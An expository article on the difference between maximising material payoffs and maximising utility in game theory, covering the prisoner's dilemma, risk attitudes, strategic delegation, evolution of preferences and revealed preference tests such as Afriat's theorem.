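# Payoff Maximisation and Utility Maximisation: When They Differ and Why Utility Cannot Be Observed Directly

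## Payoffs, preferences and utility

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the result for each person, or *player*, depends on the choices of several. In many applications, every combination of choices gives each player an explicit payoff, such as a sum of money or a score in points. A player maximises payoff if she chooses whatever brings her the most of that quantity. She maximises utility if she chooses whatever leads to the outcomes she ranks highest, whatever her reasons for the ranking. The two are much the same for a player who cares only about getting money for herself, but they may differ for one who also cares what happens to the other player. The rules of the game specify the monetary payoffs but not how the players rank the outcomes.

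### A dilemma in dollars

Take two strangers, Row and Column, in separate rooms. An experimenter asks each of them to press one of two buttons, "cooperate" or "defect". Neither knows the other's choice when choosing, they play only once, and they never meet. The experimenter then pays them according to this table:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | Row $2, Column $2 | Row $0, Column $3 |
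| **Row defects** | Row $3, Column $0 | Row $1, Column $1 |

Game theorists call this pattern the one-shot *prisoner's dilemma*, after a story in which the police tempt two suspects to confess against each other. If Column cooperates, Row gets $3 by defecting and $2 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets $1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. Row therefore gets $1 more by defecting in either case, and the same holds for Column. If both therefore defect, they get $1 each, whereas they would have got $2 each if both had cooperated.

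A rational player does not necessarily defect, because she may care about more than her own payoff. Bonanno (2015), in a game theory textbook, illustrates this with the British television show *Golden Balls*. Two contestants, Sarah and Steven, each secretly choose "split" or "steal" with $100,000 at stake. If both split, they get $50,000 each; if only one steals, that one takes everything; if both steal, both get nothing. Stealing never brings Sarah less money than splitting, and it brings her $50,000 more if Steven splits. But the argument for stealing assumes that Sarah is, in Bonanno's words, "selfish and greedy", meaning that she looks only at her own winnings and prefers more money to less. If she instead ranks the even split above every other outcome, and would rather Steven got something when she gets nothing, then splitting is better for her whatever Steven does. Bonanno adds that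 even game theorists sometimes make the mistake of taking selfishness and greed for granted.

The dollar table is a *game form*, which specifies the players, their possible moves and the resulting payoffs, but not the players' preferences. A *game* is a game form together with each player's preferences over the outcomes. Authors use different terms. Bonanno calls a game without preferences a "game-frame". In *Testing game theory*, Weibull (2000) uses "game form" for the structure of moves alone and "game protocol" once material consequences are attached. Here "game form" includes the payoffs.

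A single game form can be the basis of many games. The dollar table has four outcomes, which a player can rank in 24 orders even without ties, so two players' rankings can combine to make 576 different games. Weibull does the same count for a small bargaining experiment with three outcomes and gets 36.

### Preferences and utility functions

A *preference* is a player's ranking of outcomes, all things considered. Theorists normally assume the ranking is complete, meaning that for any two outcomes the player prefers one or is indifferent between them. They also assume it is transitive, so if Row ranks mutual cooperation above mutual defection, and mutual defection above cooperating alone, she ranks mutual cooperation above cooperating alone.

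A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome so that a higher number means a more preferred outcome and equal numbers mean indifference. If Row ranks the outcomes of the dollar dilemma purely by her own money, both columns of numbers below are correct utility functions for her:

| Outcome | One utility function | Another, for the same ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Row $3, Column $0 | 3 | 100 |
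| Row $2, Column $2 | 2 | 7 |
| Row $1, Column $1 | 1 | 6.5 |
| Row $0, Column $3 | 0 | −40 |

In an *ordinal* utility function, only the order of the numbers matters. The gap between 100 and 7 has no meaning, and neither does a minus sign. Bonanno points out that it is meaningless to say that Alice's utility from Mexican food is 10. The number is informative only when compared with another, such as 5 for Japanese food, and the comparison shows only that she prefers Mexican food.

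A player's utilities must reflect every consideration that may affect her choice, apart from her beliefs. Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen, in *Philosophy of Game Theory*, describe this as one of the theory's most important methodological principles. If Row would feel bad about taking $3 while a stranger gets nothing, her utility for that outcome must already reflect that feeling, so a theorist cannot later add guilt as a further reason to cooperate.

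### Beliefs and expected utility

When Row presses her button, she does not know what Column will do. Her *belief* is the probability *q* she assigns to Column cooperating. Each button then gives her a lottery. If she cooperates, they get $2 each with probability *q*, and she gets $0 and Column gets $3 with probability 1 − *q*. We cannot in general infer how she ranks lotteries from her ordinal ranking of the four outcomes, because her ranking of lotteries can depend on how much better one outcome is than another.

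John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of modern game theory, supplied the missing piece in 1944. They proved that if a person's preferences over lotteries meet certain conditions of consistency (completeness and transitivity among them), then there is a utility function with a convenient property. She prefers one lottery to another exactly when its *expected utility* is higher, where expected utility is the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

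expected utility = *p*₁*u*(*o*₁) + *p*₂*u*(*o*₂) + … + *p*ₙ*u*(*o*ₙ)

Here *o*₁ to *o*ₙ are the outcomes, *p*₁ to *p*ₙ their probabilities, and *u* the utility function.

In principle, we can build such a function by asking questions that never mention utility. Suppose Row's best outcome is defecting alone and her worst is cooperating alone. We give the best a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. We then ask her at what probability *p* she would be indifferent between mutual defection for certain and a lottery that yields her best outcome with probability *p* and her worst otherwise. If she answers 0.6, the utility of mutual defection is 0.6. The same question about mutual cooperation might produce the answer 0.85. Bonanno calculates that this method takes at most one question fewer than the number of outcomes, including the opening question about how she ranks them, so three questions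 are enough for the four outcomes of the dollar dilemma.

The choice of 0 and 1 for the two ends was arbitrary. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's result fixes the function only up to its scale and zero point: if *u* represents Row's preferences, so does *au* + *b* for any positive number *a* and any number *b*, and no other function does. Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in the same way, placing zero differently and using degrees of different size. Every such change preserves the ratios between differences. For this Row, the step from her worst outcome up to mutual defection (0.6) is 2.4 times the step from there up to mutual cooperation (0.25), whichever scale one picks. Economists call this richer kind of utility *cardinal*. Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen explain that even cardinal utilities, such as Row's 0.85 and Column's 0.85, cannot be compared between people, because each person's numbers depend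 on her own judgements of what is best, what is worst and which lotteries are as good as which outcomes.

### Best responses, dominance and equilibrium

A *best response* is a strategy that gives a player the highest utility against a particular choice by the others, or the highest expected utility given her belief about what they will choose. A strategy is *dominant* if it is a best response whatever the others do, and *strictly dominant* if it is better than every alternative in every case.

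Suppose Row cares only about her own money and wants more of it, and write *u*(3) for her utility when she gets $3, and so on. Her expected utility from defecting exceeds her expected utility from cooperating by

*q* [*u*(3) − *u*(2)] + (1 − *q*) [*u*(1) − *u*(0)].

Both brackets are positive, so the sum is positive for every value of *q*. Defecting is strictly dominant for her, and her choice does not depend on her belief or the exact size of her utilities.

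A *Nash equilibrium*, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a combination of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only her own. If Column has the same kind of preferences as Row, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the dollar dilemma, because from any other cell of the table, at least one player gains a dollar by switching to "defect". Both players would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, but neither can bring it about by changing only her own strategy.

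### Two meanings of "payoff"

The word "payoff" has two senses across game theory and experimental economics. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, a payoff is the number that a player's utility function assigns to an outcome. Bonanno's textbook and many others use the word in the same way. In a laboratory, the payoff is usually the cash that a subject takes home. Weibull notes that early experimenters presumed that subjects' payoffs, in the theorist's sense, were their own monetary gains.

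Money payoffs and utilities are easy to confuse because the same numbers can represent either. Bonanno gives a prisoner's dilemma with entries of 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 for a lone defector and 0 for the other player. These numbers match the dollar table, but no money changes hands. Two colleagues, Doug and Ed, are tied for a best-worker prize, and each decides whether to work overtime. Each would give up family time to win, and each is envious enough to prefer that nobody wins rather than the other man. The numbers represent these preferences. "Defecting" here means working overtime, and it is the rational choice for both men because the table already includes their reasons for and against it.

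The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* presents the same dilemma in "utils" (units of utility). Till Grüne-Yanoff considers the objection that real people would cooperate out of concern for the other player or to avoid a bad conscience. He replies that either the numbers already include such feelings or the players are in a different game with different numbers. This reply is correct when the table lists utilities, but it does not defend a prediction that people will defect when the table lists dollars, because dollar amounts leave those feelings out.

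From here on, "payoff" means the explicit, material consequence that a game form assigns to a player: money, points, or the numerical reward a learning program receives in training. "Utility" means the numbers that represent preferences.

### Three assumptions that connect payoff to utility

Predicting choice from a table of payoffs requires an assumption about how utility depends on payoff. Three assumptions are common, and they differ a good deal in strength.

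The weakest condition is *non-satiation*, under which a player prefers more payoff to less, all else equal. If Column gets $1 either way, Row would rather have $3 than $2. Both generous and envious people can satisfy this condition, since it leaves open how much they care about Column's money. In the dollar dilemma, Column's payoff is different in each of the four cells, so no two outcomes differ only in Row's payoff. Non-satiation alone therefore does not rank any outcome above another, and it gives no reason to expect Row to defect.

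The *monotonic link* is the assumption that utility depends only on the player's own payoff and increases with it. Bonanno calls such a player "selfish and greedy". The assumption fully determines the ranking in the dollar dilemma, and therefore the choice to defect. If Sarah fits this description and gets nothing either way, she does not care whether Steven wins $100,000 or nothing. Nor does she care how an outcome came about. Weibull stresses that the mathematics of game theory does not require this assumption, since a player may rank two outcomes differently even when everyone's material gains are identical, as does a person who does not want to accept stolen money.

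Some well-known theorems depend on the monotonic link or something close to it. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The economist William Vickrey showed that bidding exactly what the object is worth to you is a dominant strategy there. Bonanno shows that this result holds only if bidders do not care what a rival pays. A spiteful bidder, who wants the winner to pay as much as possible, has a reason to bid differently.

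*Risk neutrality* is the still stronger assumption that utility rises linearly with the player's own payoff, *u*(*x*) = *ax* + *b* with *a* positive, so that only the average payoff of a lottery matters. A risk-neutral player prefers a coin flip between $3 and nothing, which is worth $1.50 on average, to $1 for sure. A player who satisfies only the monotonic link may prefer either. Bonanno insists that rationality does not dictate an attitude to risk, and he notes that most people show risk aversion when the stakes are high, for instance by buying insurance.

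Assuming risk neutrality adds nothing in the dollar dilemma, because the monotonic link already makes defection dominant. The assumption matters more in other game forms, such as the *stag hunt*, in which two hunters can catch a deer only together, while either can catch a hare alone. In dollars, hunting the deer pays $2 if the other hunter joins in and nothing if he does not, and hunting the hare pays $1 regardless. Neither strategy is dominant, so the best response depends on the player's belief. A risk-neutral hunter goes for the deer if she thinks the chance that the other will join her is above one half. A hunter who also cares only about her own money, but whose utilities for $0, $1 and $2 are the 0, 0.6 and 0.85 from the earlier example, needs a chance of about 0.71. If she believes the chance is 0.6, she will hunt the hare, even though she expects the deer to pay twenty cents more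 on average. Her choice is not a mistake, and it does not reflect any concern for the other hunter's welfare.

Risk neutrality in this sense implies the monotonic link, which in turn implies non-satiation, but neither implication holds in reverse. An experimenter who sets up the dollar dilemma fully controls the payoffs, but Weibull complains that experimenters have tended to specify payoffs carefully and merely hypothesise the preferences. Row would press "defect" if she wanted only money for herself, but also if she mainly wanted to end up ahead of Column. This leaves open what evidence could show that non-satiation, the monotonic link or risk neutrality holds for her.

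## When maximising payoff and maximising utility lead to different choices

In the dollar dilemma, a player who cares only about her own money defects whatever her attitude to risk, so treating her dollars as her utilities still predicts her choice correctly. In other game forms, treating dollars as utilities gives wrong predictions. This can happen even when a player cares only about her own money, and it can happen in a different way when she also cares what others get. In some game forms, a player who is not trying to maximise her payoff even ends up with a higher payoff than one who is.

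### Attitudes to risk

A player's utility is the square root of the money she receives, so more money always gives her more utility. She can choose either $40 for sure or an even chance of $100 or nothing.

The gamble pays $50 on average, so a player who maximises her average payoff takes it. The square-root player compares expected utilities. The sure $40 gives her √40, or about 6.32, while the gamble gives her ½ × √100 + ½ × √0 = 5, so she takes the $40. She would have taken any sure amount above $25, since √25 is also 5.

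She chooses the sure amount because each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. The first $25 raises her utility from 0 to 5, but it takes another $75 to raise it from 5 to 10. The chance of getting $60 more than the sure amount therefore does not make up for an equal chance of getting $40 less.

Attitudes to risk don't affect whether a single cell of a payoff table is a Nash equilibrium, because each player compares amounts she would get for certain. In some games, however, the only equilibrium requires players to be unsure what the others will do.

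### Equilibria in which players randomise

In the following game form, Row chooses Up or Down and Column chooses Left or Right:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | Row $9, Column $0 | Row $0, Column $1 |
| **Down** | Row $0, Column $1 | Row $1, Column $0 |

If both players want only money for themselves, no cell is an equilibrium. At (Up, Left), Column would switch to Right. Row would then switch to Down, Column would go back to Left, and Row would go back to Up. The only Nash equilibrium is in *mixed strategies*, meaning that each player picks an option at random with particular probabilities.

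A player is willing to randomise only if both options give her the same expected utility, since otherwise she would take the better one. Column's probabilities must therefore make Row indifferent between Up and Down. Let *q* be the probability that Column plays Left. If Row values money linearly, Up is worth 9*q* to her and Down is worth 1 − *q*. These are equal when *q* is 0.1. If Row's utility is the square root of money, $9 gives her a utility of only 3. Up is then worth 3*q*, Down is still worth 1 − *q*, and they are equal when *q* is 0.25.

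Row plays Up half the time in both cases, because her probabilities depend only on what makes Column indifferent. A change in Row's attitude to risk therefore changes Column's behaviour but not her own. Someone who watched one pair with a risk-neutral Row and another with a risk-averse Row might wrongly attribute the difference in play to Column's preferences.

The risk-averse Row also makes more money, averaging $1.50 per game compared with $0.90 for the risk-neutral Row. This is because Column plays Left more often against her, and Row can win $9 only when Column plays Left. This assumes that Column correctly understands Row's preferences.

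To see which changes of utility leave such an equilibrium alone, we can write the condition for a general utility function *u*:

*q* = [*u*(1) − *u*(0)] / {[*u*(9) − *u*(0)] + [*u*(1) − *u*(0)]}

The value of *q* depends only on the ratio between the two utility gaps, which is 9 to 1 for the risk-neutral Row and 3 to 1 for the risk-averse one. Replacing *u* with *au* + *b*, where *a* is positive, preserves such ratios and so leaves *q* unchanged. Any other increasing transformation changes the ratio of gaps for some set of three amounts, and a game built on those amounts will have a different equilibrium. Ordinal utilities are therefore enough to find equilibria in single cells, but not mixed equilibria.

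Tewolde (2021), in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*, proves a more general result. He considers every transformation that replaces a player's utility in each cell with a function of its old value, where the function may differ between cells. The only ones that preserve the set of Nash equilibria in every game are *positive affine transformations*, which multiply a player's utilities by a positive constant and then add a constant that may depend on what the other players do.

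Suppose a risk-neutral Row also takes pleasure in seeing Column play Left, worth 5 to her whether she plays Up or Down. Up is now worth 14*q* and Down is worth 5*q* + (1 − *q*), which are still equal at *q* = 0.1. She might pay Column to play Left if the rules allowed it, but her own best responses are unchanged.

Tewolde's theorem concerns transformations that work for every game. Other transformations may still work for a particular game. For example, the dollar dilemma remains a dilemma if players care only about their own money and their utility is the square root of the amount they receive. Since experimenters usually cannot observe the shape of a subject's utility function, some pay in lottery tickets instead of dollars, a method discussed in a later section.

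### Caring about the other player's payoff

Now let Row's utility in the dollar dilemma be her own money plus *a* times Column's money. If *a* is 0, she is selfish. If *a* is 1, she wants the largest total and does not mind who gets it. Her utilities are:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2 + 2*a* | 3*a* |
| **Row defects** | 3 | 1 + *a* |

If Column cooperates, Row prefers to cooperate when 2 + 2*a* is greater than 3. If Column defects, she prefers to cooperate when 3*a* is greater than 1 + *a*. Both conditions hold when *a* is greater than ½, so above that value cooperation is strictly dominant. The threshold is the same in both cases because cooperating always costs Row $1 and brings Column $2. Row therefore cooperates if a dollar for Column is worth more than fifty cents to her.

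If *a* is 0.6, Row's preferences still satisfy non-satiation, but not the monotonic link. Her utility is 3.2 from mutual cooperation and 3 from defecting alone, so she prefers the outcome that pays her a dollar less.

We can infer little about *a* from her choice, however. A Row with *a* equal to 0.3 also violates the monotonic link, but she defects, just as a selfish Row does. The formula also describes only one of many ways to care about others. Economists have proposed other utility functions for people who dislike inequality, and later experiments were designed to test them.

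If both players have *a* equal to 0.6, they cooperate and get $2 each, while two selfish players get $1 each. But an altruist who meets a selfish player gets nothing. Whether caring about something other than one's own money costs a player money therefore depends on what the other players do, which may depend on whether they know what the player cares about.

### Preferences that other players can observe

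Two firms sell the same product. Each chooses how much to produce without seeing the other's choice, and the price is 12 minus their total output. Production costs nothing. If Firm 2 produces *q*₂, Firm 1's profit from producing *q*₁ is *q*₁(12 − *q*₁ − *q*₂), which is highest when *q*₁ = (12 − *q*₂)/2. If both firms maximise profit, they each produce 4, the price is 4, and they each earn 16.

Suppose instead that Firm 1 values each unit sold at 3 on top of the profit, perhaps because its owner likes running a large business. Its utility is now its profit plus 3*q*₁, so its best response is half of 15 − *q*₂. If Firm 2 knows this, the equilibrium is for Firm 1 to produce 6 and Firm 2 to produce 3. If Firm 2 does not know, it still produces 4, and Firm 1 responds with 5.5. The resulting profits are as follows:

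| | Outputs | Price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both maximise profit | 4 and 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| Firm 1 also values sales, and Firm 2 knows | 6 and 3 | 3 | 18 | 9 |
| Firm 1 also values sales, and Firm 2 does not know | 5.5 and 4 | 2.5 | 13.75 | 10 |
| Both value sales, and both know | 5 and 5 | 2 | 10 | 10 |

When Firm 2 knows about the preference, Firm 1 earns 2 more than a profit maximiser would, even though its output of 6 is not the most profitable response to Firm 2's output of 3. Producing 4.5 would earn 20.25. In both cases where only Firm 1 values sales, it produces 1.5 units more than the most profitable amount, which costs it 2.25. But when Firm 2 knows about the preference, it cuts its output from 4 to 3, and Firm 1 gains more from the resulting higher price than it loses by overproducing.

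A profit-maximising Firm 1 could not get the same result by announcing that it will produce 6. Firm 2 would have no reason to believe the announcement, because it would realise that Firm 1 would rather produce less once Firm 2 had cut back. The preference for sales makes the announcement credible. *Homo Moralis* (Alger and Weibull, 2013) notes that Thomas Schelling observed in 1960 that a person can benefit from being committed to behaviour that seems contrary to their own interest.

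### Strategic delegation

The owner of a firm can create this kind of commitment by hiring a manager and paying her for something other than profit. John Vickers introduced this idea, now known as *strategic delegation*, in 1985. *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) analyses it as a two-stage game. First, the owners of two firms, who care only about profit, simultaneously choose their managers' contracts. Each manager's pay rises with a weighted sum of profit (weight α) and sales revenue (weight 1 − α). The managers then learn the state of demand and each other's contracts, and choose how much to produce.

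Revenue is profit before subtracting costs, so a manager with such a contract acts as though each unit cost α times its true cost. In the example, suppose each unit costs $3 and the price is 15 minus total output. Every pair of outputs then yields the same profits as before. A manager with α equal to 0 maximises revenue and ignores the $3 cost, so she makes the same choices as the firm that valued each unit sold at 3. If the rival's manager maximises profit and knows about the contract, her firm's owner earns 18 instead of 16.

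Both owners can do this, and if they both hire revenue maximisers, they earn 10 each. Each owner still does better by hiring one whatever the other does, earning 18 instead of 16 if the other hires a profit maximiser, and 10 instead of 9 if the other hires a revenue maximiser. If revenue and profit are the only goals they can choose, the owners are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma. In Fershtman and Judd's equilibrium, where owners can choose any α, both choose 0.2 in this example and earn 11.52 each. When costs are equal, Fershtman and Judd's formulas imply profits 28 percent lower than if both managers had maximised profit.

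The direction of the result depends on how firms compete. Fershtman and Judd also consider firms that sell somewhat different products and choose prices instead of quantities. If one such firm raises its price, its rival wants to raise its price too. Owners therefore penalise their managers for sales, which leads both managers to charge more, and both owners earn more than they would with profit-maximising managers. *The equivalence of price and quantity competition with delegation* (Miller and Pazgal, 2001) shows that the difference between price and quantity competition disappears if owners have enough control over their managers' incentives. With linear demand and constant costs, owners have enough control if they can tie pay to a combination of their own firm's profit and the rival's.

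The result depends on the managers knowing each other's contracts. Fershtman and Judd defend this assumption by arguing that contracts stay in force long enough that managers would eventually learn about them, and that each owner wants the other side to know. But they do not model how managers acquire this knowledge. They also acknowledge that if demand were certain and owners could order a manager to produce a fixed quantity, the ordinary outcome without delegation would also be an equilibrium. A manager with fixed orders does not react to the other firm's contract, so the other firm's owner gains nothing by distorting it.

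The theory applies to markets with a few firms, because a monopolist has no rival to influence, and Fershtman and Judd show that contracts approach pure profit maximisation as the number of firms grows. *Executive compensation in oligopolies* (2000) estimates how managers' actual pay varies with profits and sales. The results fail to confirm the model's predictions and differ widely across firms and industries.

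In this theory, the owners want profit and the managers want pay, so nobody needs unusual tastes. But the firm, considered as a single player in the market, does not maximise its own payoff.

### Which preferences survive if payoffs decide

Preferences may also spread or die out according to the payoffs they bring. In 1992, Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari proposed a way to study this, which economists now call the *indirect evolutionary approach*. In these models, individuals choose whatever maximises their own utility. Their choices determine their payoffs, and individuals with higher payoffs pass on their preferences to more successors, through inheritance or imitation. "Payoff" here means evolutionary success, or *fitness*. In Güth and Yaari's example, players knew each other's preferences, and a preference for reciprocity was evolutionarily stable, meaning roughly that a few newcomers with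 other preferences could not spread.

The example of the two firms shows why this knowledge matters. In a large population of profit maximisers who meet in random pairs, each earns 16. A few newcomers then join who value each unit sold at 3. If everyone can recognise the newcomers, they earn 18 against the profit maximisers and become more common, but if nobody can, they earn 13.75 and die out.

Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya studied both situations in 2007, allowing for a wide range of preferences. According to the summary in *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (Wang and Wu, 2023), they found that only efficient outcomes, those with the highest possible total payoff, can survive when players perfectly observe each other's preferences. When players cannot observe preferences at all, self-interested behaviour survives.

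When preferences are observable, a more flexible kind of firm can invade a population of firms that all value sales and earn only 10 each. These newcomers treat the existing firms just as those firms treat each other, but produce only 3 each when they recognise another newcomer. Two newcomers who meet earn 18 each, the most a pair can earn if it shares equally. Newcomers do no worse than the existing firms in other encounters, so they spread.

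*Nash equilibrium and the evolution of preferences* (Ely and Yilankaya, 2001) shows that when preferences are unobservable, the population's overall play must be a Nash equilibrium of the game in which utilities equal fitness payoffs. This result concerns behaviour and does not imply that the survivors want to maximise their payoffs. In a population where everyone produces 4, a firm that produces 4 because its owner considers 4 lucky earns 16, like all the others. Selection by payoff cannot remove types that behave just like the existing population, so Alger and Weibull's stability theorem leaves them out.

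Different forms of partial observability can lead to different results. According to Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, Dekel and his colleagues found that even a small chance of seeing a rival's preferences perfectly can upset an otherwise stable equilibrium. Pardo shows that if players instead receive signals that carry almost no information, every strict Nash equilibrium (one in which each player would lose by switching) remains stable, however often the signals arrive. In the model of *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2019), some individuals can deceive others about their preferences, while in the remaining encounters both sides observe each other's preferences. Essentially only efficient outcomes can be stable in this model, and under some further assumptions an efficient outcome is stable only if the gain from deviating is smaller than the effective cost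 of deception.

Alger and Weibull keep the assumption that people cannot observe each other's preferences, but drop the assumption that people meet at random. People often interact with relatives, neighbours or others who have learned the same values. Alger and Weibull measure this tendency with an *index of assortativity*, σ. When a new type is very rare, σ is the probability that one of its members meets another. It is 0 under random matching and ½ for siblings.

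Suppose σ is ½ in the population of profit-maximising firms, and a few newcomers produce 3 instead of 4. No firm can tell newcomers from profit maximisers. Half the time a newcomer meets another newcomer and earns 18, and half the time it meets a profit maximiser and earns 15. It earns 16.5 on average, more than the profit maximisers' 16. Under random matching, it would almost always meet profit maximisers and earn only 15.

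More generally, let π(*x*, *y*) be the payoff from choosing *x* against someone who chooses *y*. A rare newcomer who chooses *x* in a population that chooses *y* earns on average

(1 − σ) π(*x*, *y*) + σ π(*x*, *x*).

If members of the existing population choose as though this expression were their utility, no newcomer can do better by choosing differently. Alger and Weibull call a person with a utility function of this form *homo moralis*, with a "degree of morality" κ in place of σ. She gives weight 1 − κ to her own payoff and weight κ to the payoff she would get if the other person did the same as she does. She maximises her own payoff if κ is 0, and follows a version of Immanuel Kant's principle that one should act as one could want everyone to act if κ is 1.

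Alger and Weibull's main theorem is that homo moralis with κ equal to σ is stable against every type that would behave differently, if she has only one best response to her own equilibrium behaviour. In the two-firm example, the stable output is 12/(3 + σ), which is 4 under random matching and about 3.43 for siblings. Payoff maximisers can persist if they behave as the stable type does. In one of Alger and Weibull's prisoner's dilemmas, they do so when σ is below ¼. Payoff maximisers can also persist for any σ if each person's payoff depends only on her own choice.

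Homo moralis differs from the altruist described earlier, but the two are hard to tell apart in the dollar dilemma. Homo moralis cooperates there when κ is greater than ½, and the altruist does so when *a* is greater than ½. Their choices differ in the stag hunt, where catching the deer takes both hunters. If the other hunter is certain to go for the hare, an altruist with *a* equal to 1 does so too, since chasing the deer alone would help nobody. Homo moralis with κ equal to 1 still goes for the deer, because that would be best if both hunters did it.

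Later work has challenged the theorem. *Homo Moralis and Regular Altruists* gives a counterexample and a repair, and shows that the result fails if players can use mixed equilibria or coordinate on different roles. When mixed equilibria are allowed, holders of any stable preference behave like ordinary altruists. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) objects that homo moralis cannot account for several experimental regularities if π is money, and that it is unclear how to define π otherwise. The theorem is about fitness, so applying it to money in a laboratory requires a further assumption about how money relates to fitness.

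In Wang and Wu's model, individuals choose their partners, and a set of pairings is stable only if no two people would both prefer to leave their partners for each other. When people can observe each other's preferences, payoff maximisers may fail because they get stuck in inefficient equilibria. Those who care only about the total payoff may also fail, because they accept partners who take most of it. Types that combine the two concerns do better. One such type insists on efficient play and only then seeks the largest payoff for itself. Another, which Wang and Wu call "parochial", gets utility only from dealing with its own kind and seeks the largest total payoff within such pairs.

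When preferences are private, only the parochial type keeps its advantage. If a person of the other type leaves a bad partner, the stranger who accepts her offer may have different preferences and treat her worse. A parochial person gets no utility from outsiders anyway, so she risks nothing by leaving one. Parochial individuals therefore end up with each other, play efficiently, and earn on average at least as much as any competing type. In Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya's model, private preferences protect self-interested behaviour partly because people cannot choose whom they meet.

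## What choices can establish about a utility function

In the models described so far, the theorist specifies what each player wants and deduces what that player will do. An observer of real people has to work backwards, from what they do to what they want. Economists first developed the basic theory of this inference for shoppers, whose choices are easier to interpret than those of players in a game because a shopper does not have to guess what anyone else will do.

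### Revealed preference

Suppose a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have bought another for the same money or less. If she always buys the basket she likes best among those she can afford, she must like the first at least as much as the second. Economists say she has *revealed a preference* for the first basket, an idea Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938. His *weak axiom* requires that a shopper who reveals a preference for one basket over another never reveals the opposite preference on another occasion, as *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019) explains.

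The weak axiom compares only two baskets at a time. Suppose the shopper buys a single piece of fruit on each of three days:

| | Apple | Banana | Pear | She buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Day 1** | $2 | $1 | $3 | Apple |
| **Day 2** | $3 | $2 | $1 | Banana |
| **Day 3** | $1 | $3 | $2 | Pear |

She picks the apple over a cheaper banana, the banana over a cheaper pear, and the pear over a cheaper apple. No two of these choices break the weak axiom, because each day the third fruit cost more than she spent. Together, however, the three choices form a cycle. In 1950, Hendrik Houthakker proposed a *strong axiom* that rules out cycles of any length.

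Samuelson and Houthakker assumed that the observer knows what the shopper would buy at every combination of prices. In 1967, Sydney Afriat found a condition that applies to a finite list of purchases. Economists now call it the *generalised axiom of revealed preference*, or GARP.

Let *x*ₜ be the basket she buys on occasion *t*, let *p*ₜ be the prices at the time, and let *p*ₜ·*x* be the cost of any basket *x* at those prices. Write *x*ₜ R *x*ₛ if *x*ₛ would have cost no more than *x*ₜ on occasion *t*, so that *p*ₜ·*x*ₜ ≥ *p*ₜ·*x*ₛ. Write *x*ₜ P *x*ₛ if it would have cost strictly less. Purchases satisfy GARP if no sequence of them has the form

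*x*₁ R *x*₂ R … R *x*ₖ and *x*ₖ P *x*₁.

Under the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP), if a chain of revealed preferences leads from one basket to another, the shopper never buys the second when the first would have cost less. GARP is slightly weaker than the strong axiom because it allows for indifference, so she may buy different baskets on two occasions when both cost the same.

For example, suppose two goods cost $1 and $2, and a shopper buys 2 units of the first and 4 of the second, written (2, 4). Later the prices are $2 and $1, and she buys (4, 2). She spends $10 each time, but the other basket would have cost only $8. She could have bought that basket and spent the remaining $2 on more of both goods. If she always wants more, the basket she chose must therefore have a higher utility than the other. Her first purchase implies that (2, 4) has a higher utility than (4, 2),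 and her second implies the reverse, so no increasing utility function fits both purchases.

### Afriat's theorem

Anyone who maximises an increasing utility function satisfies GARP, because utility cannot fall along a chain of revealed preferences and then turn out to be higher at the end than at the start. Afriat proved the converse, which is more surprising. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, present his theorem as the equivalence of four statements about a finite list of purchases:

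1. The purchases fit some *locally non-satiated* preference, meaning that for every basket there is another one very close to it that the shopper likes better.
2. The purchases satisfy GARP.
3. There are numbers *u*ₜ and positive numbers λₜ, one of each for every purchase, such that *u*ₛ ≤ *u*ₜ + λₜ *p*ₜ·(*x*ₛ − *x*ₜ) for all *s* and *t*.
4. The purchases fit a utility function that is continuous, concave and strictly increasing in every good.

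A preference or utility function fits a consumer's choices if it ranks no basket she could afford above the one she bought. A utility function is concave if the utility of a mixture of two baskets is at least the average of their utilities, weighted in the same proportions as the mixture.

The third statement looks obscure, but it supplies the utility function. We can think of *u*ₜ as the utility of the basket bought on occasion *t*, and of λₜ as the utility of an extra dollar at that point. Now define the utility of any basket *x* as the smallest of the numbers

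*u*ₜ + λₜ *p*ₜ·(*x* − *x*ₜ),

taking one such number for each purchase. The inequalities guarantee that the basket she bought on occasion *t* gets a utility of exactly *u*ₜ. Any other basket she could have afforded then cost no more, so *p*ₜ·(*x* − *x*ₜ) is zero or negative and the basket's utility is at most *u*ₜ. Her purchase was therefore as good as anything available. A computer can check quickly whether suitable numbers exist.

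Suppose the shopper in the earlier example had bought (4, 3) at prices of $1 and $2, and (3, 4) at prices of $2 and $1. She again spends $10 each time, but now each basket would have cost $11 on the other occasion. Neither purchase reveals a preference for one basket over the other, so GARP holds. Setting both *u*'s to 0 and both λ's to 1 gives a utility function that fits her choices. Its value is the smaller of *a* + 2*b* − 10 and 2*a* + *b* − 10, where *a* and *b* are the quantities of the two goods.

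### What passing the test leaves open

Many other functions fit the same two purchases. Since ordinal utilities have no fixed scale, any increasing transformation of a function that fits will also fit. The purchases also do not fully determine how the shopper ranks the baskets. With *u* = 0 for the first purchase and *u* = ½ for the second, Afriat's construction yields a utility function that ranks (3, 4) above (4, 3). Swapping the two numbers reverses this ranking.

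The theorem also shows that we have to assume some form of non-satiation before we can test anything. Dziewulski and colleagues note that a constant utility function fits every possible list of purchases, because a shopper who is indifferent between all baskets might buy any of them. Once we rule this out by requiring local non-satiation, the first statement implies the fourth without further assumptions. If any locally non-satiated preference fits the purchases, so does a function that increases in every good.

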